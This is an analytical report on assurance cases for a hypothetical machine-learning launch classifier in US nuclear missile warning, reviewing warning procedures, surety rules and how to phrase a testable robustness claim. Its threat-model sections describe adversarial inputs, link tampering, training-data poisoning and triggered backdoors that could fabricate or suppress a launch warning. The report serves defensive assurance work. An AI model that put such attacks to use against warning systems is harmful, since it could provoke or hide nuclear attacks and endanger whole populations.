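# Building an assurance case that a nuclear warning model can withstand deliberate manipulation

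## Missile warning, learned models and assurance cases

Missile warning means detecting missile launches, judging whether they threaten a country or its allies, and telling its leaders in time to act. In the United States it belongs to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network of people, equipment and procedures that keeps the President informed about an attack and connected to the nuclear forces. Computers have helped with missile warning since the 1950s, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote in advance. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that in today's missile early warning, rule-based software identifies a launch and its trajectory, and human operators check the result.

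Machine learning replaces the written rules with examples. Engineers feed a program many recordings whose correct answers they know, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those answers. The resulting model can detect patterns that nobody knew how to write down. Because nobody wrote these patterns down, nobody can tell from the model's code how it will respond to an input unlike any in its training, and an opponent may search for such an input.

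An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Here the system is a warning model, a machine-learning component that helps decide whether sensor data show a missile attack, and the property is that the model keeps working while someone tries to deceive it. Open sources contain no assurance case of this kind, so the model discussed here is hypothetical.

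### From launch to conference

The fullest public description of the American system is a 111-page instruction issued in September 2011 by Strategic Command, the military command responsible for the nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director, Hayes (2026), examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation). Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, though Hayes argues that the basic design still holds.

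Responsibilities have since shifted. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* (2025), Space Command has taken over the ground and space sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that fuses their data. Strategic Command is still responsible for the integrity of the warning system as a whole. Anyone adding a new component to the chain would presumably have to satisfy both commands.

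Missile warning starts with infrared satellites, which can detect the heat of a ballistic missile's exhaust against the Earth below during the boost phase, while its engines burn. Cortino and Murphy (2026) report in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that the satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff. These satellites form the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), for which the Space Force is developing successors. A Mission Control Station in Colorado turns their data into event reports, and a second ground site can run in parallel as a backup.

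Strategic Command divides the next part of the work into three roles. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means sorting the launches that threaten US interests from those that do not, using features such as location and heading. Notification means getting the result to the command centers, by computer link or by voice. In each role the staff can trade performance against the rate of anomalous reports, but according to the instruction, no setting brings that rate to zero. Launches are common, and nearly all of them are unrelated to a nuclear attack on the United States. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at the Colorado base, and combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day.

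After its engines burn out, the missile coasts, and ground-based radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track it. They cannot detect it until it climbs above their horizon, so for a time the infrared report may be the only one available.

Staff at the warning centers then take over, correlating the reports and making a recommendation to the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command for the defence of North American airspace. The commander validates and characterizes the event and warns both governments. Officers bring others into the assessment through conferences, which are structured calls among command centers and, if the event looks serious, national leaders. The 2011 instruction mentions a National Event conference and a National Threat conference. In figures from the 1980s that Hayes reproduces, routine conferences more than doubled relative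 to the late 1970s, conferences to evaluate a possible threat rose fourfold, and only six events went on to a threat assessment conference. No comparable current numbers are public.

An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes. The President has only a fraction of that time to decide, because the rest goes to detecting the launch, waiting for radar, assessing the warning and getting orders to the crews. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would leave less time.

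In regional warning, which the military calls theater warning, short-range missiles arrive so quickly that local commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster ones. Under the instruction, strategic warning reports should be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous", though Hayes doubts that real information is ever unambiguous. The two kinds of warning share satellites and some ground equipment, so a learned model installed at the shared stage would serve two sets of users with different tolerances for false reports. An assurance case that justified the model for one set would not necessarily justify it for the other.

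The main protection against a mistaken strategic warning is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. An infrared satellite detects hot exhaust, while a radar detects radio waves reflected off a solid object, so sunlight glinting off a cloud may fool the satellite but should not affect the radar. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a potential threat. The 2011 instruction is slightly looser, since it lets a sensor site notify command centers based on its own detection. The two accounts are consistent if the first notification starts the assessment and the second sensor confirms it, but in that case people begin to react to infrared data alone.

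The second sensor is also not always available. Strategic Command rates each sensor type by how much of a defined threat area it covers, with green for 75 percent or more, yellow for at least 25 but less than 75 percent, and red for less than 25 percent. The protection also depends on how independent the two sensors are, and a shared fault or a well-planned deception could undo that independence.

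### What officials have said about AI

A learned model could be used at several points along this chain. It could help with detection by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, as Agahi (2026) describes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. It could help with discrimination by filtering out tracks that do not behave like missiles. Further along, it could merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture. It could also monitor the sensors for malfunctions, and Agahi notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. There is a serious case for using AI here, because false alarms are dangerous and operators have more data than they can read.

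Official enthusiasm is fairly new. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly. By 2025 Strategic Command's annual statement to Congress had a section on it. In the passage that Mishra and Reiner quote, the command promises to use machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning. But the promise does little to address manipulation, because an operator misled by a corrupted score is still in the loop. In the same passage, the command writes of bridging a gap "toward adopting" machine learning in the nuclear architecture, which suggests that much of the adoption still lay ahead in early 2025.

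Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, has kept to this line. In his 2025 answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he favoured feeding data from non-traditional sensors into the warning system, which would give people or software more to sift. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that at the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the jobs the Pentagon is doing while it modernizes nuclear command and control. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he calls for machine learning to give US forces an advantage in decisions, and for protecting the integrity of the information behind those decisions. He does not specify in either remark where in the warning chain a model would go.

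The most concrete written plan is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. DIU wants AI software that fuses video, satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports into a running account of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, and ideally within two. Bidders must supply confidence scores, a record of where data came from, and documentation that lets the government evaluate the models and their training data. The alerts should be able to support an analyst in the loop, a human supervising on the loop, or an automated workflow. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the request as an effort to cut through the confusion of missile defense. The request, with responses due by 24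 September 2026, is for prototypes and does not single out nuclear warning.

There is much less evidence of actual use. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Agahi qualifies the report with "if successful", so it is unclear whether the software has been fielded. NORAD does have a tool named Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner credit it with faster threat assessment, but they describe a system that combines data, not one that decides whether a launch has taken place. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated into NC3. They reason partly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with US nuclear weapons laboratories, but that work concerns research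 and the evaluation of language models. They acknowledge that they are drawing inferences, since much of the system is secret. The public record therefore contains evidence of a firm intention to use AI around missile warning, some development work, and at least one fielded data-fusion tool, but not of a learned model classifying launches in the strategic warning chain.

### A hypothetical launch classifier

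Suppose the Space Force wanted to install a classifier at the detection stage. Its input is a short sequence of infrared images from a satellite, each 64 by 64 pixels, so a sequence of 20 images contains 20 × 64 × 64 = 81,920 brightness values. Its output is a single launch score between 0 and 1, which appears on an operator's screen. When the score reaches a threshold, the screen marks the sequence for attention.

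The hypothetical classifier receives no radar data. Radar crews report separately, through their own equipment, and the operators and their superiors combine those reports with the classifier's output. The classifier also does not judge whether a launch is an attack, so a satellite launch and a missile test should both score high. Its developers trained it on past satellite recordings, adding simulated launches to cover missiles that no satellite has yet recorded. They froze its parameters before delivery so it does not keep learning in service.

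Let *x* be the input sequence, *f*(*x*) the score and *t* the threshold. An opponent may want to fabricate an attack, so that *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* when no missile has left the ground, or suppress a real one, so that *f*(*x*) < *t* when a missile is rising. Raising *t* makes fabrication harder and suppression easier, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold protects against both, which is one reason a single figure for the classifier's "robustness" would not be very informative.

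### Three routes to a wrong score

An opponent can influence the model's score in three ways, which differ in what the opponent must control and when. Security engineers record these details in a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change.

An attacker can alter the scene that the sensor records. They might stage a heat source that resembles a rising plume to fabricate a launch, or mask a real plume or surround it with distractions to suppress one. Decoys and camouflage are old methods, but learned models add a particular weakness, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can flip a classifier's answer even when a person would notice nothing odd. Physics partly limits an attacker on the ground, who cannot set 81,920 brightness values at will and has to work through real heat, real weather and a satellite whose exact position and settings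 may be uncertain. Encryption does not prevent these attacks, because the satellite accurately records a scene that the attacker has arranged.

An intruder could also tamper with the radio links, relay stations, processing computers or software updates between the satellite's detector and the operator's screen, changing the images before the hypothetical classifier receives them or the score afterwards. Cortino and Murphy count AI-assisted disruption of sensor data among the threats to NC3, and note that its communications run partly over commercial infrastructure. The warning system already sends messages over more than one path, which makes a message likelier to arrive, but showing that it arrived unchanged takes something else, such as a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check. This is the most familiar of the three routes in conventional computer security. The quality of the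 model also matters least here, because even a perfect classifier would give the wrong answer about a forged image.

The third route is to tamper with the training data or the model file, possibly years before any crisis. Somebody who can slip altered recordings into the training set, or change their labels, may cause the model to learn false patterns. The worst version is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour placed in a model during training or supply and set off by a chosen trigger. A backdoored launch classifier could pass every ordinary test and miss a launch only when a particular pattern of heat appeared beside the plume. An insider or a supplier could also replace the numbers that make up the model file. A signature on the file would prove that nobody had changed it since the signing, but not that it was clean when signed.

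Many of the real launches available for training a missile warning model are tests by the countries whose attacks it is meant to detect. Those countries decide what to fire, when, and with what exhaust, so they can shape part of the training data without breaking into any computer system.

An opponent with patience could combine the routes, planting a backdoor early and staging the heat pattern that triggers it later.

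### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

An assurance case supplies the reasoning that connects the test reports, design documents and security audits for the hypothetical classifier. Without that reasoning, a reviewer might read them all and still not know whether the model is fit to field. The case starts from a claim, which is a statement that can be true or false. The claim ultimately rests on evidence, such as a test log or a mathematical proof. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the context sets the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold. A large claim usually rests on several smaller ones, each of which rests on others or on evidence, so a full case forms a tree.

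Two notations are common for drawing the tree. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, and Adelard, a London safety consultancy, developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The two differ more in vocabulary and drawing conventions than in logic.

| Element | In Goal Structuring Notation | In Claims, Arguments, Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | a "goal", in a rectangle | a "claim", in an ellipse |
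| Argument | a "strategy", in a parallelogram | an "argument", in a rounded box |
| Evidence | a "solution", in a circle | "evidence", in a rectangle |
| Context | its own symbol, attached to a goal or strategy | usually part of the claim's wording, or a note |

A very small piece of a case for the hypothetical classifier could run to four lines, with invented numbers:

- **Claim:** The classifier marks fewer than one in 10,000 sun-glint sequences as a launch.
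- **Context:** The threshold stays at its delivered setting, and the satellite is of the type that supplied the training data.
- **Argument:** Glint recorded after training ended is a fair sample of the glint the classifier will meet in service, so its error rate on the sample estimates its error rate in service.
- **Evidence:** In a test on 30,000 such sequences, the classifier marked none.

The arithmetic is sound. If the true error rate were one in 10,000, a run of 30,000 independent sequences without an error would happen only about 5 percent of the time, so the test supports the claim at roughly 95 percent confidence. A reviewer would examine the third line more closely. Glint in the coming years may differ from glint in the test, for example if the satellite's orbit changes or its detector ages. A specific reason to distrust a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument is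 called a defeater. The developers would have to answer this one or admit that they cannot.

The same argument fails against a deliberate opponent. Unlike sunlight, an attacker may search through millions of possibilities for one that fools the classifier, so an average over a fair sample has almost no bearing on what that attacker will find. The claim about glint could be true of a classifier that a competent adversary could fool at will. A case about manipulation needs claims that specify the attacker, and evidence gathered by people who were trying to make the model fail. The developers cannot decide alone how strong that evidence must be, because the United States already has demanding rules for what may interact with its nuclear weapons, under its nuclear surety programme of safety, security and control measures.

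## What US nuclear surety rules accept as proof

Open sources contain no US rule on how much evidence a machine-learning component in missile warning would need. The closest rules are those for the weapons themselves. They come from the Department of Defense, which holds the deployed weapons, and the Department of Energy, which designs and builds them through its National Nuclear Security Administration. The Air Force adds detailed software rules, which also bind the Space Force until it publishes its own.

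### Four standards and the word "prevent"

The basic text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), also known as DoD Instruction 3150.02, which took effect on 17 December 2024. It contains four surety standards. Each calls for positive measures, which are design features, safeguards and procedures adopted expressly to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The measures must prevent:

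1. a nuclear yield from a weapon that is involved in an accident or incident, or that a crew has jettisoned;
2. deliberate pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing of a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of a competent authority;
3. inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized pre-arming, arming, launch or release.

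Pre-arming means configuring a weapon so that the later steps will start the sequence that ends in a detonation.

The fourth standard used to require only adequate security. The Department of Defense press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* explains that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, while the weapon systems were coming to rely on digital technology. "Digital means" now covers any method of logical access to the hardware, firmware or software that generates, processes, stores or communicates data, which would include altering a file from another continent. The glossary still defines unauthorized access as close physical proximity to a weapon, so a remote intrusion would have to count as an unauthorized action instead. The new wording takes effect only as the services revise their own rules, and the August 2022 edition of the Air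 Force's software manual still has the old version.

For an assurance case, the definition of "prevent" matters more than any of the four standards. The Department of Defense's glossary defines it as "to minimize the possibility of occurrence of an undesired event", with no implication of absolute assurance. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (DOE Order 452.1G, approved in August 2026) reaches the same position from a different definition. In that order, the word does imply absolute assurance, which nobody can guarantee, but prevention is still a primary goal.

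Neither department requires proof that a disaster is impossible, so a reviewer applying these definitions could not reject the hypothetical launch classifier merely because an image that fools it might exist. But "minimize" doesn't specify how much risk reduction is enough. The Department of Defense decides that through certification, an official judgment on the evidence, rather than a numerical threshold. Before nuclear operations begin, and again throughout a system's life, the responsible military department must certify that the procedures, people, equipment and software involved can safely perform their nuclear functions.

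### Two independent measures for each accident

The Department of Energy is more exact about what that evidence should show. For each credible scenario that could lead to an unintended nuclear detonation, or to a violent reaction of the weapon's high explosive, it requires a positive measure that interrupts the scenario and a second, independent measure that does so if the first fails. If lightning strikes a building where technicians are working on a weapon, for example, one measure might be a shielded enclosure and the other an electrical barrier inside the weapon. Two measures that work only in combination count as one. Ideally, the first measure acts early in the chain of events and the second acts late.

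The department also ranks the measures. Engineers should eliminate the hazard unless that is impossible or impractical. If they cannot, they should use an engineered measure, preferably a passive one that works without detecting or doing anything. Administrative measures, such as procedures and rules for staff, are for hazards that engineering cannot control.

For a warning model, eliminating the hazard would mean keeping the classifier out of the strategic warning chain. A passive engineered measure might be a display wired so that the classifier can add a mark to the satellite data but cannot hide any of it. Officials most often promise a human in the loop, which is an administrative measure and belongs at the bottom of this ranking. Administrative measures count, and the surety rules rely on them heavily, but a developer who offered only an attentive operator would have to explain why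 nothing better was practical.

The rule of two has one exception. An operation that lacks the second measure but is adequately safe by other means may go ahead only if the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security approves it, which makes a senior official accountable for the gap.

The rule covers only accidents and honest mistakes. In explaining the rule, the department defines an initiating event as something that happens by itself or an unauthorized act without malevolent intent. Separate standards cover sabotage, but they do not specify how many measures are required.

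### What the numerical limits cover

The Department of Energy sets two main limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation in new and refurbished weapon designs. In normal environments, meaning the conditions planners expect in storage, transport and operation, the probability must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million for each credible accident or exposure. Both limits apply before the weapon receives its enabling stimuli, the special signals and physical conditions that operate its safety devices in real use.

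The Department of the Air Force (2023) sets further limits in DAFMAN 91-118, its manual on the design of nuclear weapon systems. These limits cover faults in the missile or aircraft that carries the weapon.

| Unwanted event | Limit | Counted over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature detonation in normal environments | 1 in a billion | one weapon's lifetime | Department of Energy |
| Premature detonation in abnormal environments | 1 in a million | one accident or exposure | Department of Energy |
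| Accidental ignition of a missile's engines in normal environments | 1 in 10 million | one missile's lifetime | Department of the Air Force |
| Inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-launched missile in normal environments | 1 in a trillion | one missile's lifetime | Department of the Air Force |

Nobody can test a billion weapon lifetimes, but engineers can reach a failure probability of one in a billion by combining barriers. If three barriers fail independently, each with a probability of one in a thousand, all three fail together with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A saboteur, unlike lightning, may know where the barriers are and would try to defeat all three in one operation. The probability that all three fail could then be close to the probability that the saboteur gets in at all.

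This is probably one reason the public limits cover only accidents. The Department of Energy requires positive measures against malevolent acts but gives no probability in its public text. New weapons "should" also have design attributes that prevent deliberate unauthorized use, in line with a classified attachment. The department says the attachment contains delay times, meaning how long the use-control equipment must hold somebody off. Its contractors show compliance through evaluations against standards that the order calls qualitative.

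The Department of the Air Force does put numbers on some deliberate attacks. The same manual on weapon system design requires designers to protect launch and authorization codes to "numerical standards" for unauthorized launch, but it does not print the figures and refers designers to the department's safety staff for them. Codes are a special case because the designer sets the odds. If a code has *N* equally likely values and the equipment locks after *k* wrong attempts, an attacker who can only guess succeeds with probability *k*/*N*, however skilled they are. With a random 12-digit code and three attempts, that is three in a trillion. An attacker looking for an image that fools a classifier is in a much better position, because each attempt on a copy of the model may show how to improve the next one, and nobody knows how many fooling images there are.

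The Air Force also has a rule for human acts that doesn't require a probability. Until someone initiates authorized nuclear actions, no two independent human errors or unauthorized acts may result in a weapon's authorization, pre-arming, arming, launch or release. This is closer to what a warning model needs, because it is based on the acts an opponent must carry out. It is still an imperfect fit, because planting a backdoor and staging its trigger are two acts in a single plan and so are hardly independent.

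A borrowed number could mislead even for accidental errors, because the units differ. Suppose the hypothetical classifier scores one sequence per second, an invented rate. Over 30 years it would score about 950 million sequences, so an error rate of one in a billion per sequence should produce roughly one false mark. To keep the chance of any false mark below one in a billion over those 30 years, the error rate per sequence would have to be about one in a billion billion. A developer could quote "one in a billion" for either the rate per sequence or the chance over 30 years, but no feasible test could support the 30-year claim.

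### Software rules and a neural network

The most detailed rules on evidence are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020, amended 2022). Many of its requirements end with the statement that verification activities "should prove" compliance. Verifiers may use tests, demonstrations, inspections and analysis, and a mathematical proof is rarely what is meant. The Air Force notes that running the software is more likely to expose odd behaviour in a complex system than reading about it.

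How well would the hypothetical classifier meet the manual's requirements if it is a neural network, a learned model made of layers? Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer.

A neural network warning model would have trouble meeting the rule on source code. All source code, including code generated automatically by a tool, should be intelligible and easy for the verifiers to audit. They may consult documentation and models of the system, but not as the sole basis of their evaluation. The program that runs the network is a short piece of C that anyone competent can read. But the Air Force also counts data files and external parameters as software if they affect what a weapon system does, and that includes the network's stored numbers. An auditor could read each of these numbers, of which there are perhaps millions, but none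 is meaningful alone.

Traceability is even harder to demonstrate. The developer has to trace each nuclear surety requirement through the specifications, design, implementation and tests, down to the lowest unit of the software, typically a single function. An engineer can point to the function that rejects sun glint in a conventional program, but in the network all the layers together produce that behavior. The developer could trace the requirement to the training recordings that contain glint and to the tests that measure whether the network rejects it, but not to a specific unit of the network that implements it.

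Deterministic execution, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, is difficult but not necessarily impossible for a neural network. The Air Force expects software to be reproducible both when developers compile it and when it runs. Its coding standards must mandate determinism, although the ban on methods that make the order of execution unpredictable covers only software that cancels critical signals or returns a weapon to a safe state. Neural networks often run on processors that do many additions at once, in an order that can vary. Because the processor rounds each sum, a different order can change the last digits of the score, which could matter if the score is very close to the threshold. Developers can fix the order if they accept slower processing. But determinism does little against manipulation, because a deterministic classifier gives an attacker's image the same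 wrong score every time. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can therefore rehearse more reliably.

A neural network could easily pass some of the manual's other checks, but passing them would be little evidence that it can withstand manipulation. The Air Force prefers to look for unused code with statement coverage testing, which records whether each line of a program runs during the tests. In a conventional program, this would expose a hidden function that never runs. But a simple network performs the same arithmetic for every image, so a single test image may run every line, and a backdoor would use those same lines. The software must also check that incoming data has valid values, but an image made to deceive the classifier can consist entirely of valid brightness values.

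The Air Force sometimes accepts a mechanism that is hard to analyse if developers can test it exhaustively. One example is wear-leveling, which moves data around in a memory chip so that no part wears out early. The Air Force forbids it in certain critical memory unless developers have tested every possible combination of addresses. Developers cannot test the classifier exhaustively. Even if each of its 81,920 brightness values could only be dark or bright, there would be 2⁸¹⁹²⁰ possible inputs, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

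A frozen model can easily meet several important rules. Software may not modify its own instructions, and the classifier does not learn in service. Only the certified configuration may go into operation, and verifiers can check this by comparing the installed copy with the certified one bit for bit. Developers can place the model's stored numbers in memory that the program can read but not change. They can also export a trained network to C, one of the three programming languages that the Air Force recommends for new software.

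Comparing copies shows whether the fielded model is the certified one. The independent verifiers are also supposed to rebuild the software from its source and check that the result matches the delivered version. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent would be to repeat the training, which gives identical numbers only if the developers have recorded and fixed everything that affects the outcome, including the order of the data, the random starting values and the hardware.

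Certification also makes updates slow. For nuclear critical software, the Air Force certifies each release as a whole and does not allow continuous delivery, the practice of releasing small changes as soon as they pass automated tests. The delay protects against careless or malicious changes, but it would also apply to repairs. If testers found a new way to fool the classifier, commanders would have to either switch it off or keep using it with the weakness until a retrained version passed certification.

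Of the manual's requirements, the one for a safe state fits warning systems worst. When software detects a fault it cannot recover from, it must stop all critical signals and revert to a known safe state, which for a weapon means doing nothing. The Air Force therefore treats a failure to pass on a launch command as a reliability problem and generally not a safety one. A warning classifier has no equally safe default, because a low score during a real attack is a dangerous failure. The developers would have to design a safe state, perhaps a screen that shows the score as unavailable and leaves the operators with the unprocessed images.

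A program office that cannot comply with a requirement, or is unsure whether it can, should seek a deviation, which is formal permission to depart from the requirement. A neural network would need several deviations, and the office would have to state in each request which kind of evidence is missing.

### Whether the rules reach missile warning

This section assumes that the surety rules apply to a warning model, but as publicly worded they probably do not. The Department of Defense defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and its means of delivery, together with the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures and personnel. The definition does not mention warning sensors. "Support equipment" more naturally means equipment that supports the weapon or its carrier, though someone could try to stretch the phrase to cover an infrared satellite.

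The software manual has a similar scope. The Department of the Air Force applies it to software that handles data used to target, pre-arm, arm, launch, release, authorize or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. Its rules are organized around critical signals, which start with an authorized person's intent and end with an action on the weapon. Warning comes before that intent. Similarly, software for planning aircraft missions needs no nuclear safety certification, because the operator establishes human intent by entering the target data afterwards. By the same logic, a launch score that an officer reads on a screen would fall outside the manual's scope. The manual would cover a model that sent its output directly to launch-control software, however, because it also applies to software that interfaces with anything in its scope.

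The numerical limits also cover only what happens after the decision. The Department of the Air Force marks authorization "not applicable" in the table of probabilities in its other manual. For aircraft, its safety evaluators must assume that someone has already activated the authorization device.

Widening the definitions would not close the gap, because the system could meet all four standards and still start a nuclear war over an attack that never happened. Suppose an opponent stages a convincing heat source and the hypothetical classifier marks it as a launch. Radar coverage is poor, the commander validates the event, and the President orders a response. The crews receive genuine orders and carry them out. No weapon has had an accident, so the first standard is met. A competent authority directed the launch, which meets the second. The launch was neither inadvertent nor unauthorized,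 which meets the other two.

A Department of Defense instruction defines a launch as deliberate unauthorized use if the proper command authority has not approved it, and names the President as the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons. The definition does not require the approval to rest on true information, so it does not support the view that an order obtained by deception is unauthorized.

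The surety rules also do not cover suppression, which keeps a leader from learning that an attack is under way, because they concern the condition of the weapon. The department's definition of surety includes preventing any degradation of a weapon's effectiveness, and the Department of Energy is concerned with "denial of authorized use", meaning acts that stop a weapon from working when its owners want it to.

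A classified rule may fill the gap. The Department of Defense leaves the safety, security and control of nuclear command and control to a separate directive, S-5210.81, which it lists as classified. A 2015 presidential directive with a similar title is also classified. Either could contain requirements for warning systems, which a program office would have to follow. Outsiders cannot tell whether any such requirements are stricter or looser than the public surety rules, or whether they address machine learning. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction governs warning directly, but its public parts describe the qualities of a good report and contain little about evidence against deliberate deception.

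### What Congress has required

Congress has addressed AI in nuclear systems mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. In the act for fiscal year 2025, it declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the President's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. The policy concerns how a decision is carried out and sets no standard for the information on which the President decides.

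The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, does not appear to go further. The overview of its nuclear provisions in the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers missiles, bombers and warheads but does not mention AI or human control. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, and none of those they call most notable concerns nuclear decisions.

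Two of those provisions could still affect a warning model. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI systems that covers data poisoning, insider threats and adversarial tampering, and to apply it to contractors. Section 1533 requires a standard way of assessing AI models, due in June 2027, and assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and a launch classifier on a few consoles might have fewer users. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the threshold could exclude some of the highest-stakes uses. They also quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth takes nearly the opposite approach to the surety rules, arguing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

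Congress may add more in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel had approved provisions on the subject by July 2026. One, proposed by Senator Mark Kelly, would keep humans in authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). As of mid-October, the House version of the bill had passed the full House, but the Senate version had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

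### A burden inferred by analogy

The burden of proof for a warning model is therefore partly inferred by analogy, because the strict rules apply to weapons and their controls, and no public text extends them to the hypothetical classifier. The analogy is based on the consequences of failure. The Department of Energy gives nuclear explosives special treatment because an accident or unauthorized act could have unacceptable consequences, and a launch ordered on a false warning could be at least as bad as one caused by a malfunction.

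One can also reasonably argue for a lighter burden of proof. A critical signal acts on a weapon, while a launch score only reaches an operator, and further sensors, several officers and the President stand between the score and any order. Rules written for the last step may be too strict for an early one, and they would make warning less safe if they kept out a classifier that would have reduced false alarms. This argument is weaker the more people rely on the score, especially in the minutes when infrared data are all they have.

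The rule of two measures applies well to a warning model if extended from accidents to attacks. For each credible way of manipulating the score, the developers would have to name two independent measures that interrupt it. The classifier's own resistance to deception could count as at most one of them. The configuration rules apply unchanged. The audit and traceability rules also apply, but the developers cannot fully meet them, so they would have to say so and offer other evidence instead.

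The numerical limits should not be applied to the warning model, because they describe accidents and use units that do not match the classifier's work. For sabotage, the public rules for the weapons require a set of measures and a judgment, by people independent of the developers, that those measures are adequate. They do not require a probability that sabotage will fail. A warning model could be assessed the same way, provided that its developers first state exactly what they claim it can withstand.

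## Writing the top claim and breaking it into parts

The simplest top claim for the hypothetical launch classifier would be "The classifier is robust", but no evidence could settle it because it does not specify which failures it rules out. If a tester fooled the classifier with an image sequence, the developers could reply, perhaps fairly, that nobody could stage such a scene, that an operator would have noticed the mistake, or that they had only meant robust against bad weather.

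The reply about weather would even fit the normal usage of "robustness". *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness as a model's ability to perform well on inputs similar but not identical to its training data. Its examples are flooded roads and failed sensors. A classifier could be robust in this sense and still miss a launch that an opponent had disguised.

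In their templates for safety arguments about autonomous vehicles and drones, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) observe that claims such as "the system is adequately safe" are too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. One of their remedies is concretion, which means defining some aspect of a claim more precisely. The claim about the classifier needs five such definitions.

### From "robust" to a testable claim

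The top claim starts with the classifier's function: "The classifier marks infrared sequences that show a missile launch and leaves other sequences unmarked." This statement is specific enough to be shown false, and it leaves out jobs the classifier does not do, such as judging whether a launch is an attack.

The claim still doesn't mention an attacker. Adding "even when an attacker described in the threat model tries to change the result" lets testers know which attackers to imitate.

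The top claim then states the operating conditions, which are the delivered threshold, the type of satellite that supplied the training data, and a trained crew on duty. Without them, someone could cite the case to support using the classifier with a satellite whose type of detector was absent from the training data. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example, in which developers build and test a classifier for good light and users later rely on it in the dark.

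The tolerated effect on the warning decision is harder to write. The claim should set its limit at the crew's report, because the damage comes when the crew reports a launch that did not happen or fails to report one that did. If an operator recognizes a wrongly marked sequence as sun glint, the operator has lost only a few seconds. A natural limit is what the same crew would have reported without the classifier, using the older software and the unprocessed images. An opponent could sometimes deceive that crew too, so the claim should require only that the classifier not make the crew easier to deceive.

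The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) says that where AI replaces older technology or human decisions, developers may be able to argue that it is no riskier than what it replaces. This comparison has to be made separately for each type of attack, because a classifier could make fewer mistakes overall but give an opponent one reliable new way to cause them, which the opponent would then use.

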